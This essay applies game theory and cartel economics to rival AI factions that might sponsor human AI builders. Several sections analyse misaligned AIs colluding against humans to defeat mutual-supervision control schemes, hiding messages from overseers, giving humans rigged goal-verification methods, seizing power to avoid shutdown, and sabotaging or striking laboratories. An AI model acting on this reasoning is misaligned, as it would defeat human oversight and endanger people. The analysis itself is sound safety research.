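In *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad*, Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz (2008) studied pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power. A military dispute, anything from a threat to a war, began in 4.3 percent of the years when one of the pair had a civil war, against 2.1 percent of other years. They then examined 431 disputes that occurred during a civil war, which they estimated was about 150 more than the normal rate would have produced. They found that 156 of the disputes arose from the civil war itself, because a state had intervened to help the rebels, a government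 had attacked rebels or their hosts abroad, or the fighting had crossed a border. These could account for the whole excess.

Not every civil war in their data had a foreign sponsor. Schultz (2010), in *The Enforcement Problem in Coercive Bargaining*, studied sponsorship directly and found that support for rebels was associated with a substantially higher risk of military disputes between states, and with deadlier and more frequently repeated ones. In Schultz's model, disputes can arise even when both states prefer a compromise to a fight, because one of them can promise to stop helping the rebels and then secretly start again. Agreements to limit support are unlikely to reduce violence unless they are monitored or the state under attack makes concessions of its own.

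Human builders would make this problem worse, because a later agreement can't undo a finished AI. If a training run takes six months and B discovers it after four, B has two months to decide whether to believe A's promise to stop the run. A may not be able to keep that promise. Salehyan points out that a sponsor can bargain with its support for rebels only if it can make them stop, and a laboratory that already has the chips and the know-how may carry on without A. An early attack would then look safer to B than a deal, even if B would have preferred the deal.

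The laboratory is B's obvious target because it is weaker than A and destroying it removes the danger most directly. A would lose some hardware, but the engineers and people who live nearby or depend on the same power station could die. Byman's *Why be a pawn to a state?* notes that proxies and states exploit each other, but that the proxies often suffer heavily. If A had promised to protect the site, it would have to fight B or abandon its client, and every other client would see which it chose.

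If B attacked A, more of the harm would fall on the faction responsible. Jordan hosted Palestinian fighters in the 1960s, and when they raided Israel without Jordan's permission, Israel retaliated. The fighters also set up their own checkpoints and collected taxes, and in September 1970 Jordan moved to expel them by force. But A is roughly as strong as B, so B could lose as much as it destroyed in such an attack, and C and D might be drawn in. The fighting would also endanger people who had never backed any builder.

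Retaliation in kind would be less violent at first. Gleditsch and colleagues note that Sudan supported the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda mainly because Uganda was supporting rebels in southern Sudan. If B answered A by equipping a human laboratory of its own, more humans would be able to build AI, which they might welcome. But A, B, C and D would all have two possible newcomers to fear instead of one.

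B might also keep its discovery secret. Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars* (2018) argues that rival powers often help conceal each other's covert interventions, because publicity would create pressure to escalate. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft. The American government knew but kept quiet because it feared that public anger would force it into a wider war. Its silence helped confine the fighting to Korea, where most of the people killed were Korean.

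AI factions may have no voters to calm, but they would still have to consider how other factions interpreted their actions. If B exposed A's laboratory and then did nothing, C and D might conclude that they could do the same as A without consequences. By staying quiet, B could tolerate or sabotage the project without having to prove its resolve, but C and D would remain unaware of an AI that might threaten them.

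The human builders would bear more of the risk from sabotage. They might see chips fail and training runs crash without ever learning that a rival faction was responsible, and their sponsor might not tell them if it also wanted to avoid a wider conflict. Sabotage could also make the AI itself more dangerous. If the rival tampered with the training data and the run finished anyway, the resulting AI could have goals that neither the builders nor the two factions had chosen.

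## When does each faction gain more from restraint than from sponsorship?

A newcomer AI endangers every faction, but most of the benefit goes to its sponsor. A faction can therefore gain by backing human builders even when all the factions would be better off if nobody did. A small model can illustrate which factors determine when this happens, but its numbers are invented, so it can't provide an estimate of how likely sponsorship is.

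### A game with five factions

Suppose each of n factions chooses every period (say, a month) whether to sponsor one human builder. A sponsor gains b per period, perhaps from having an extra ally. Each sponsored builder reduces every faction's payoff by h per period, including the sponsor's.

A faction that sponsors gains b and loses an extra h, so it benefits if b is greater than h. The n factions together gain b and lose nh, so sponsoring harms the group if b is less than nh. When b is between h and nh, the factions face what economists call a collective-action problem, in which each does better by sponsoring, regardless of what the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if none had sponsored.

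Let n be 5, b be 6 and h be 2. The table gives one faction's payoff per period.

| Other factions that sponsor | If it refrains | If it sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +4 |
| 1 | −2 | +2 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | −2 |
| 4 | −8 | −4 |

A lone sponsor nets 4, while the other four factions lose 2 each. Sponsoring is always worth 4 more than refraining, so in a single round every faction sponsors. Each then gains 6 and loses 10, for a net loss of 4.

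With only two factions and the same b and h, each would still gain 2 if both sponsored, so they would have no reason to ban anything. If all sponsored, three factions would break even, and four or more would lose. The range of b that creates a dilemma widens with the number of factions, from 2 to 4 with two factions, to 2 to 10 with five, and 2 to 20 with ten.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that large groups are worse than small ones at achieving what all their members want, because each member gets only a small share of the benefit from its own effort. Whether this applies to the factions depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a newcomer takes 10 points of computing power, split evenly among the existing factions, and backing it is worth 4 points to the sponsor. If there are two factions, the sponsor loses 5 points and so refrains. If there are ten, it loses only 1 and goes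 ahead. But if the newcomer might destroy everyone, a sponsor has just as much to fear in a large group as in a small one.

### The threat of retaliation

The factions face the same choice every period, so each can make its restraint conditional on the others' restraint. Suppose they agree that nobody will sponsor human builders, and that if anyone does, all of them will sponsor from then on. A faction that keeps the agreement gets 0 per period. One that breaks it gets 4 per period until the others find out, and −4 in every period after that.

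Whether a faction gains from breaching the agreement depends on how much it cares about later periods. The discount factor d is the value today of one unit of gain next period. If d is 0.9, a gain of 10 next period is worth 9 now. A d below 1 can reflect impatience, or a chance that the world will change so much by next period that the agreement no longer matters.

Let k be the detection lag, the number of periods for which the sponsor profits before the others retaliate. The two sides of its calculation are:

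- gain before discovery: 4 + 4d + … + 4d^(k−1) = 4(1 − d^k)/(1 − d)
- loss after discovery: 4d^k + 4d^(k+1) + … = 4d^k/(1 − d)

The loss is at least as large as the gain if d^k is at least 1/2. With d at 0.9, d^6 is about 0.53 and d^7 about 0.48, so the loss exceeds the gain only if the others discover a breach within six periods. If they discover it after six periods, the sponsor gains 18.7 and then loses 21.3, both in today's value. If they discover it after seven, the sponsor gains 20.9 and then loses 19.1.

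This is a special case of a rule for cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2005) compares the temptation T, a firm's extra profit per period from cheating, with the deterrent D, its loss per period after the cartel collapses. In this report's notation, the cartel can last if d^k is at least T/(T + D). For the factions, T and D are both 4.

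Overgaard and Møllgaard also consider cheating that rivals discover only by chance. With the factions' numbers, a one-in-nine chance of discovery each period is enough to deter a breach if retaliation starts in the next period. The breach would then last nine periods on average, which is longer than any fixed lag that would still deter it. Chance discovery can deter a longer breach because the sponsor might be caught in the first period, and it cares most about the early periods.

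More patient factions could manage with much slower detection. If d were 0.99, they would have 68 periods to find a breach. An AI that doesn't age might well be patient, but if it expected a rival to win outright within a year, it would have little reason to care about later years. If d were only 0.5, the other factions would have to find the breach within one period.

More factions can also make restraint easier to maintain, because more of them would retaliate against a breach. With the same b and h, four factions must find a breach within three periods for restraint to hold, while ten factions have 14 periods. This holds only if each added faction does as much harm to each of the others as before. If the harm that five factions would have borne were spread across ten, so that h was 1, the ten would have to find a breach within five periods.

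The threat is partly believable, because once one faction sponsors, every other faction gains by doing the same. But all five would then be losing 4 per period, so they would all benefit from forgiving the culprit and restoring the agreement. A faction that expects to be forgiven has less to fear from breaking the agreement.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee restraint either. Overgaard and Møllgaard point out that patient firms can settle into many stable patterns, including one in which they never collude. To collude, they need a common understanding of what each will do, and talking about their plans may be essential for reaching it. Information about each other's past actions becomes useful later, for policing the agreement. If the factions never reached such an understanding, or it broke down, five factions could end up sponsoring human builders, adding five new AIs to the world.

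### Catching a secret sponsor

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) argued that a cartel's success depends largely on how well its members can catch one another cheating. A firm that secretly cuts its price wins customers from the rest, so it gains more than it would by keeping to the agreement. Once the others notice, they match the lower price and the advantage disappears.

Secret discounts are harder to hide when they go to many customers. If a rival has a 1 percent chance of hearing about each discount, its chance of hearing about at least one is 63 percent with 100 customers and almost 100 percent with 1,000. Stigler therefore expected cartel members to keep to the agreed price with small buyers and to undercut it for large ones. A faction that sold training chips to a thousand small laboratories would almost certainly be found out, but it might be able to supply one government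 undetected, although a large data centre is much harder to hide than a discount.

Rivals can catch more cheating by combining what they know. In one of Stigler's examples, ten sellers share 100 customers. One seller could use secret price cuts to raise its sales by about 50 percent if the others watched it separately, but by only 29 percent if they pooled their records. But a firm that supplies records may itself be cheating. Similarly, a faction that secretly backs human builders could join the search for them and send the searchers to the wrong country.

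Stigler expected a cartel with weak enforcement to set prices only a little above the competitive level, so that members would gain little by cheating. The factions could likewise ban less. Suppose their agreement let each faction rent a finished AI to a human group, which creates no newcomer and brings half the benefit of sponsorship, 3 per period. A faction would then get 3 by complying and 4 by secretly backing a builder. It would gain 1 per period by cheating instead of 4, and would lose 7 per period instead of 4 if the agreement collapsed. The agreement would therefore deter cheating even if the others took up to 19 periods to discover it, instead of six.

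An agreement that let humans use AI but not build it would therefore be easier to keep than one that cut them off from AI. This assumes the sponsor wants workers or allies, not a neutral AI that its rivals would trust.

### When every faction is in danger

Most of the harm from a newcomer might come from a small chance of disaster. Suppose each newcomer brings a 0.2 percent chance per period that every faction loses 1,000. The expected loss is 2 per period, so h is still 2 and the dilemma is unchanged. If the chance is 1 percent, h is 10. A lone sponsor would get 6 − 10 = −4, so each faction would refrain without any agreement, inspections or threats.

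The change comes at 0.6 percent, where h equals b. Below 0.12 percent, the factions would all gain even if they all sponsored builders. The collective-action problem exists only between those two figures, and a modest change in the estimated risk can move the factions above or below that range. Joint restriction would need the least policing when human-built AI was most dangerous to the factions, because none of them would want to break it.

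In the game so far, a fifth newcomer does as much harm as the first. But an AI that escaped and copied itself around the world might do most of the damage alone. Suppose the first newcomer costs every faction 10 per period and later ones add nothing. A faction that sponsors when nobody else does gains 6 but loses 10, for a net of −4, so it refrains. If another faction is already sponsoring, it loses 10 anyway and can recover 6 by backing its own builder, so either every faction sponsors or none does.

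This resembles a weakest-link good, where the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets (Hirshleifer, 1983, *From weakest-link to best-shot*). If the people of an island each build a stretch of its sea wall, the lowest stretch decides whether the island floods. Groups come closer to providing enough of such a good than of other public goods, because anyone who does too little also loses the benefit. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed that people left the work to others least often in weakest-link games.

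Refusing to supply human builders is also a weakest-link problem if the builders need only one supplier. But the encouraging result applies to the factions only if a faction loses by supplying the builders when the others refuse. In the original game a lone sponsor gains 4, so a faction can profit from doing this.

Even when a faction would lose by being the first to sponsor, restraint depends on trusting the others to refrain too. In the version where the first newcomer does all the damage, a faction that sponsors gets −4 whatever the others do. If it refrains, it gets 0 if nobody else sponsors and −10 if anybody does. It should therefore sponsor if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that another faction has. With four other factions, the chance reaches 40 percent if each has about a 12 percent chance of secretly backing a builder. With nine others, 5.5 percent each is enough.

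Human builders could take advantage of this. Stigler noted that buyers often invent offers to see whether other sellers will match them. A government that had received nothing from faction A could tell B that A had promised it 50,000 chips. If B's suspicion rose above 40 percent, B would start sponsoring builders in response to an offer A never made.

### Factions that disagree or care about different things

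Suppose four factions put the chance of disaster at 1 percent per newcomer and the fifth puts it at 0.1 percent. The fifth faction then estimates h at only 1, so it expects to gain 5 if it is the only sponsor. It still expects to gain 1 if all five factions sponsor, so the threat of universal sponsorship doesn't deter it.

Honest mistakes could produce such a faction. If the true chance is 1 percent, and each of five factions independently has a one-in-ten chance of estimating it below 0.6 percent, the chance that at least one will want to sponsor is 41 percent. With ten factions, it is 65 percent. Sharing evidence would help, but factions that wanted a ban would have reason to exaggerate the danger, and would-be sponsors to play it down.

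A sponsor might also expect to escape most of the harm, for instance by making its client's AI secretly loyal to it. If a newcomer makes each of the other factions lose 10 but its sponsor only 3, the sponsor gains 3 by acting alone. The dilemma then returns at a level of danger that would otherwise have prevented it. Retaliation would still strongly deter the sponsor, because it is protected only from its own client's AI and would lose 40 per period to the other factions' four clients. The threat would be enough even if the others took 24 periods to find the breach.

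The sponsor could just as well be the most exposed faction, since the new AI may know the sponsor's hardware and methods best. Suppose a newcomer reduces its sponsor's payoff by 7 per period and every other faction's by 2. A faction that sponsored would then have a net loss of 1 per period, so it would leave human builders alone even if the other factions were in little danger.

Rivalry changes the results more than any of this. In the game, each faction counts only its own gains and losses, but faction A might accept a loss if B lost more. In the extreme case, a faction cares only about how far it is ahead of its rivals' average. When h is 2, a lone sponsor gets 4 and its rivals get −2 each, so it is 6 ahead. When h is 10, it gets −4 and they get −10 each, so it is still 6 ahead. The size of the harm doesn't affect its lead because the harm falls equally on everyone.

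Retaliation wouldn't deter this faction either, even if its sponsorship were detected immediately. If all five factions sponsor human builders, each gets −4 and nobody is ahead, which this faction considers no worse than mutual restraint.

Few factions are likely to be so unconcerned about their own destruction. A faction that counted half of its rivals' average loss as its own gain would value sponsoring alone at 5 and universal sponsorship at −2. To deter it, the others would have to discover its breach within three periods instead of six. It would refrain on its own only if the chance of disaster was above 1.2 percent, twice the threshold for a faction concerned only with itself.

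Cartels have a possible remedy for this. Stigler thought that fixing each firm's share of the market was probably the most efficient way to prevent secret price cuts, because a firm that sold more than its share would have to give up the extra profit. The factions could agree on shares of the world's computing power and transfer some to restore those shares whenever a newcomer changed the balance. A would then gain nothing by weakening B. But the factions would have to measure one another's computing power accurately, and a faction that had just pulled ahead would have to give up the computing power that could keep it ahead.

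### Who pays to stop a human builder

A human group that already has chips, or has a secret sponsor, can keep building until somebody intervenes. Suppose one client in the original game reduces each faction's payoff by 2 per period forever. With d at 0.9, the present value of that loss is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 for each faction. The sponsor gains more than it loses, so only the other four want the client stopped.

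If destroying the laboratory reduces a faction's payoff by 15, including the risk of a fight with the laboratory's sponsor, any of the four would gain a net 5 by doing it alone. It would gain the full 20 if another faction did it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes this kind of game, in which a single volunteer can provide what everyone wants. Unlike in the sponsorship game, a faction's best choice depends on what the others do. It should strike if nobody else will, and wait if somebody will.

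If the factions can't communicate and all reason alike, each has to choose at random whether to strike. Striking gives a faction 5 for certain, and waiting gives it 20 if one of the other three strikes. The two options are equally good when there is a one-in-four chance that at least one of the other three strikes, which means that each strikes with a probability of about 9 percent. The chance that nobody strikes is then 68 percent, even though each of the four would strike if it knew the others wouldn't. With nine factions, that chance rises to 72 percent.

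Being able to choose again each period doesn't help much. Waiting a period does a faction 2 units of harm but postpones a loss of 15, and that delay is worth 1.5 to it. Since waiting leaves the faction just 0.5 worse off, the same reasoning gives only about a 4 percent chance per period that anybody strikes. The laboratory would survive for more than 20 periods on average, perhaps long enough to finish its AI.

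Human volunteers don't follow these calculations closely. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had people play the game once in groups of 3 to about 100. A higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups, and volunteering didn't fall steadily as the groups grew. The percentages for the factions are best read as a warning that inaction is possible even when every faction wants to act.

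Diekmann concluded that the game has a definite rational answer only if the players can communicate freely. The four factions could draw lots, take turns or contribute 3.75 each. They would still have to trust one another to contribute, but their disagreement would be about who carries a burden that any of them could carry.

If a strike requires 30, no faction would strike alone, since it would give up 30 to save 20. All four could split the 30 at 7.5 each, for a net gain of 12.5 each. Two of them could also do it at 15 each, so every pair has some reason to wait for another pair to act. If a strike requires more than 80, the total the four would save, even a shared strike isn't worth it.

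The sponsor can use this to protect its client. It only needs to raise the cost of a strike from 15 to above 20, so that no faction will act alone, even if the laboratory remains vulnerable to all four together. A lone sponsor's net gain of 4 per period is worth 40 today, so it could afford a good deal of protection. The others could instead offer it 48 to abandon the client, each paying 12 to save 20. But such payments would give the factions a reason to become sponsors themselves.

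Inequality among the factions would make enforcement more likely. If the client harmed one faction by 6 per period, that faction would avoid a loss of 60 by destroying the laboratory and would lose 30 by acting alone. The others would benefit without contributing, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. Greater danger would also make enforcement more likely. If h were 10, one client would harm each faction by 100, so any of them would have reason to strike even though it would lose 30 by doing so.

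Hirshleifer called a good "best-shot" when the largest single effort determines what everyone gets. Destroying a laboratory is an example, because a second successful strike adds nothing to the first. His analysis found that groups fall even further short of providing enough of these goods, and Harrison and Hirshleifer saw the most free riding in their best-shot experiments. A single faction can supply human builders or destroy what they have built. The supplier keeps the gain from its client, but a faction that pays for a strike shares the benefit with all the others.

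The supplier's help may also outlast the strike, because the engineers keep what they have learned. If the engineers could rebuild after five periods, a strike would save each faction only 8.2 instead of 20, which is less than the 15 it requires, so no faction would strike alone. The four together would save nearly 33, so they could still gain by splitting the 15, but they would have to strike again every time the laboratory reopened. They might eventually prefer to take over the chip factories that every human builder depends on, a much larger job that no single faction would want to take on alone.

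## Could rival AI factions reach a joint ban and keep it?

In the five-faction game, every faction does better if none of them backs human builders than if all of them do. To get that result, the factions would have to agree on a ban and catch any faction that broke it. Thane Ruthenis expects advanced AIs to be good at this kind of cooperation. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (Ruthenis, 2023) responds to a proposal to control AIs by having them supervise each other, in the hope that AIs with different goals would have no loyalty to one another and would report any plot. Ruthenis expects the AIs to side with each other against humans instead.

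Rival AIs might coordinate by predicting one another's choices without talking, reading one another's code, or planning to build a shared successor. Ruthenis thinks they would probably do these things, but that they could also win by the more ordinary means of negotiating with each other faster than humans can join in. Ruthenis was writing about AIs that cooperate to take what humans have. A ban on backing human builders requires more cooperation, because each faction has to give up something it could use against the others.

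### Predicting what a rival will do

Ruthenis argues that for any given goals and situation there is one best action, so AIs that get better at reasoning will come to reason alike. Each could then examine its own plans to work out whether the others would keep a secret bargain or betray it, since they would all be planning the same thing. Ruthenis compares this to two criminals, questioned separately, who know each other well enough to invent the same alibi. Humans would be left out of the bargain because they couldn't predict the AIs this way.

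A two-faction version of the sponsorship game shows how alike the factions would have to be. Suppose a faction gains 3 from sponsoring a human builder, and each builder reduces both factions' payoffs by 2.

| | B refrains | B sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −2, B gets +1 |
| A sponsors | A gets +1, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If B's choice has nothing to do with A's, A does better by sponsoring. Suppose instead A thinks B will make the same choice as A with probability q, whichever choice that is. Refraining is then worth −2(1 − q) to A, and sponsoring is worth 1 − 2q, so refraining is better only if q is above 75 percent. Decision theorists disagree about whether A should reason like this, since A's choice doesn't cause B's.

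The larger problem is that the best action depends on an AI's goals and situation, as Ruthenis's premise allows. In the earlier example, a newcomer took 5 points of computing power from A and 15 from B. Two perfect reasoners in those positions could predict each other perfectly and still disagree about whether to back the builders. Prediction would be more useful for enforcement, because B could predict A's plan before any chips moved.

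### Programs that read each other

Factions that don't think alike might still cooperate if each could see how the others make decisions. Game theorists study this using games in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program before it acts. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player could do better by changing only its own program.

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, describes Tennenholtz's example, a program that cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. In the two-faction game, A and B would each submit this:

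- If the other program is identical to this one, refrain.
- Otherwise, sponsor.

Both programs find a match, so both refrain and each faction gets 0. If B submits anything else, A's program sponsors, and B gets −1 at best. Neither faction gains by changing its program, so the ban holds even if they play only once, and it doesn't depend on patience or a threat of later retaliation.

But one extra space in B's program would make the match fail. Oesterheld calls this equilibrium fragile and proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does what its opponent would do against it. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. In practice, even short programs have been hard to read. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which entrants wrote programs that received their opponents' code. Analysing that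 code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

Being able to read each other's code also doesn't lead players to choose a ban. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that if a pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium of the original game, then a pair of programs that always take those actions is also an equilibrium. If A and B both submit "always sponsor", neither gains by changing its program, so they still have to agree on which programs to submit.

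### AIs that are hard to read

Training a modern AI produces a network of billions of numbers, and even the people who train it can't tell from them what it will do. Leskelä notes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and still mostly can't explain its behaviour from the map. AIs that different developers trained by different methods might understand one another less well than humans do, since humans share an evolutionary history and are adapted for cooperation. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models played games by submitting programs, but reading another model's program is much easier than reading the model itself.

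Leskelä thinks AIs may eventually redesign themselves to be readable, because trustworthy AIs could make more profitable deals. Until they do, advanced AIs might be poor at making credible promises, even if they were better than humans at almost everything else. A ban would therefore be hardest to agree on early, when human builders would also be most likely to matter.

Checking an AI's incentives may be impractical even if its design is known. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, a January 2026 paper by Denis Saklakov, cites proofs that finding the best plan can require too much computation when an agent sees only part of its surroundings. The proofs cover the hardest cases, and Saklakov notes that real problems often have structure that makes them easier.

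Factions that can't read one another could build an arbitrator, a system with far more computing power than theirs whose only job would be to judge whether they meant to keep their promises. Leskelä suggests that if they built it together while watching one another, no faction could easily bias it. It would need to keep growing as they did, and might use more resources than their agreements saved. It would also be a new AI more capable than any of them, which is close to what they wanted to stop humans from building.

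Chains of trust are a less demanding option. If A can read B because they share much of their design, and B trusts C because of their past dealings, B can vouch for each to the other. But B would then be very well placed to deceive both.

### Negotiating faster than humans can join in

Ruthenis also makes a simpler argument that does not depend on this technology. Oligarchs who hate one another still exploit a country's poor together, and rival colonial powers have cooperated to enslave the peoples they conquered. Ruthenis's explanation is that the strong talk to one another more often and more precisely than the weak can talk to them, so their bargains come to favour the strong.

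The post describes a hypothetical tribe that offers to help one of two rival industrial nations against the other. The nation likes the offer, but it meets its rival many times before it meets the tribe again. It hints at the offer to win small concessions. This makes the rival suspicious, so a trap that would have worked no longer does. Eventually the rival makes a better counter-offer, and the two nations cheat the tribe.

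The argument fits human builders well in some respects. AI factions could exchange thousands of proposals while a government waited for its cabinet to meet. If A won a concession from B by threatening to back that government, A might never need to carry out the threat.

But the tribe in the story can offer little compared with what the nations can offer each other. Ruthenis likens its offer to promising two more paperclips to an AI that is negotiating over the galaxy. Human builders may have more to offer if two coalitions are almost equal and a newcomer could decide which one is stronger. To keep A from backing the builders, B would then have to give A as much as A expected to gain from that advantage. Faster talks would help them find such a concession, if one existed, but wouldn't help B learn whether A had accepted it and backed the builders anyway.

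### Why a deal that suits everyone can still fail

Rivals often fight even though a settlement would leave both better off. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains why with a standard model from political science. Suppose A and B each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of what they are fighting over. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40 percent.

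If each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56 percent from a war, and no split can give both sides that much. Goldstein thinks disagreements about the odds would be especially likely between humans and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the two sides have never fought before, and each has reason to bluff. Goldstein was writing about conflict between humanity and AIs of roughly human ability. AI factions might find it easier to agree about the odds, since they could share data quickly and analyse it in similar ways, but they would also have no past wars to learn from and just as much reason to bluff.

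A settlement can also fail because one side expects to grow stronger. If B is about to finish a much better model, it might sign a ban this year and demand an exemption next year. A can foresee this and might prefer to get a client while it still can. Goldstein adds that sometimes the settlement itself changes who is stronger, as when two countries bargain over high ground that would give either a military advantage. An inspection agreement could shift power between AI factions in the same way. To prove that it had no hidden laboratory, A would have to show B all its data centres and supply routes, which would help B in a war. A might therefore refuse even if it had nothing to hide, and B couldn't easily tell whether A was cheating.

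The ability to make firm promises can make agreement harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AIs, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may commit before they learn that their demands are incompatible. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026, models this more generally. The AIs decide what to commit to, when, and how much to learn about the other's commitments first. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that they can read each other's code or will reach an equilibrium.

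A might bind itself to sign a ban only if it could keep one client, while B bound itself to sign only if nobody kept any. Each would have hoped to make the other give way, but neither could back down, so there would be no ban.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's proposed remedy is a "safe Pareto improvement", a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AIs could agree that if talks fail, they will simulate a war and honour its result instead of fighting a real one. The group thinks advanced AIs would probably adopt such methods, but might make hasty commitments that rule them out. A simulated war could settle which faction gives up a client, with nothing destroyed, but the factions would still need a way to check that the loser had done so.

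Leskelä warns that the factions' past conduct offers little reassurance if the stakes are rising. An AI may keep its promises while they matter little, planning to break one when it could win outright. In the sponsorship game, the stakes were the same every period. In reality, ten years of restraint towards small laboratories might be poor evidence of what a faction would do if a client could give it control of most of the world's computing power.

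*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* also suggests that one dissenter could upset an agreement. Its main model has one AI deciding whether to seize power from a human authority that might shut it down. Saklakov shows that peace is stable in this model only if the expected value of seizing power is lower than that of cooperating. For several AIs, he conjectures but does not prove that if even one would lose nothing by seizing power, it could start a conflict that drew in the rest. Two AIs might cooperate against humans, or one might attack humans first to get ahead of the other.

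Having several human groups could make this worse. They might compete for an AI's support in what Saklakov calls "an auction for the AGI's allegiance", and one group's offer could make a takeover worthwhile for an AI that had been content to cooperate. Saklakov's conjecture is about seizing power, not backing builders, but a ban on sponsoring human builders has a similar weakness, because one faction could accept a good enough offer and break an agreement that all the others wanted to keep.

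### Proving that nobody is backing a builder

An agreement not to back human builders is harder to check than an agreement to divide 1,000 power stations equally between two factions. Each faction can count its 500 stations, but it has to be satisfied that the other isn't backing human builders anywhere in the world.

Suppose 2,000 sites could hold a large training run, and the factions inspect all of them every month. If an inspection wrongly flags an innocent site one time in 1,000, there will be two false alarms a month on average, and only about 14 percent of months will pass without one. A ban that collapsed at the first alarm would probably not survive its first month, even if every faction was honest. The factions could wait for stronger evidence before retaliating, but they would then take longer to detect real violations. Even if an alarm led to a real laboratory, it might have no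 sponsor, or one that the inspectors couldn't identify.

Rival AIs might be able to check a ban by reading one another's minds. Instead of searching the planet, faction A could search faction B's memory for any sign that B was backing human builders, an option human arms inspectors don't have. But A would have to be sure that it was reading the real B. B might show A one program and run another in a data centre that A had never seen. If B consisted of ten thousand copies, a single unexamined copy could be running the secret project.

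Leskelä notes that an AI could also cheat by secretly changing something in its surroundings before making itself fully readable. B could leave a small separate AI to supply a client, then erase its own record of doing so. B would then pass the inspection because it would no longer hold any record of a client.

A ban on supplying chips to human builders would be easier to check than a ban on everything that might help them. Suppose the factions jointly ran the only factories that could make training chips, and these produced a million a year. A secret shipment of 50,000 would leave the count 5 percent short. Chips that humans already had would eventually wear out. Sharing training methods would be harder to detect, because a faction can send a copy and keep the original. But methods are of little use without chips, so watching the factories might be enough as long as there were only a few.

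Each new chip could also require a monthly code from every faction to keep working, so that any faction could shut down another's client by withholding its code. Leskelä thinks simple automatic mechanisms like this can be easier to trust than the AIs that set them up, though they cope badly with surprises and a clever party may find a way around them. In this case, a sponsor would look for a way to run the chips without the codes.

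### Tools for trust can work for humans too

According to Ruthenis, humans couldn't join the AIs' agreement because they wouldn't know how to check an AI's goals. The AIs could teach them, but none would want to divide the future among more parties, and if humans pressed one for the method, it could give them a convincing fake.

Yet a method that let A verify B's goals could also let humans verify A's and discover the plot. This risk is greatest while humans still train and inspect AIs, since developers would be looking for the same method. Ruthenis suggests that AIs might communicate through messages hidden in ordinary text that only a superintelligence would notice. They could propose a plot that way, but a hidden message doesn't prove that its sender will keep a promise.

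Once the factions were established, humans might have neither a method for detecting an AI's secret loyalties nor the computing power to use it. Their best chance of getting the method might be from a faction that wanted to expose a rival. Humans could test it on small models they had trained to have known goals, but a rigged method might pass those tests and still give false results for the factions' AIs.

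Better verification would also make sponsorship safer, since a faction that could check a rival's goals could also check those of its client's AI. Suppose this reduced the harm to a sponsor from its own client's AI from 2 to 1 per period in the five-faction game. A lone sponsor would then gain 5 per period instead of 4, and each faction would lose 3 instead of 4 if all of them sponsored. With a discount factor of 0.9, the others would have to discover a breach within four periods instead of six. Verification would therefore have to speed up detection by at least that much to keep the ban as secure as before.

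### Would a merged successor end the rivalry?

The factions could avoid having to keep policing one another if they became a single AI. *Trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares two AIs to two companies that can either trade or merge. Trade requires bargaining and contract enforcement. A merged company avoids some of this but has to keep its managers and employees working towards its goals. AIs might avoid both problems by building a third AI that maximised a weighted average of their goals, and giving it everything they owned. They would only have to check the new AI while they were building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI was running.

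Ruthenis sees such a successor as an obvious way for AIs to divide what they took from humans. Any of the AIs might try to sabotage the successor in its own favour, but Ruthenis expects them to handle this at least as well as humans handle treaties, perhaps with help from cryptography.

The factions would also have to choose carefully how to average their goals. Suppose A's goals get a weight of 0.6 and B's get 0.4, and each faction values every unit of resources equally. Moving one unit from B's goals to A's then adds 0.6 to the total and subtracts 0.4, so the successor would spend everything on A's goals, and B would refuse to sign. The factions could instead fix the share of resources each side gets, but they would have to agree on the split. DiGiovanni lists the goals of a jointly trained successor among the things AIs might bargain over.

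The prospect of a merger could make sponsorship more attractive in the short run if computing power determined each faction's share of the merged group. The newcomer in the earlier example would raise A's share of the two factions' combined computing power from 50 to 56 percent. If the two factions merged the next day and left the newcomer out, A would keep that advantage permanently.

If rival AIs merged completely, they would have no use for human proxies, because no rival would be left to use them against. Humans would face one AI with the motive Soares described for stopping them from building another. In 2019, Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argued that merged AIs would need no laws to keep the peace with one another. Humans therefore couldn't count on those laws to protect them, as the economist Robin Hanson had hoped when he suggested that AIs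 would respect human property because they used the same laws among themselves.

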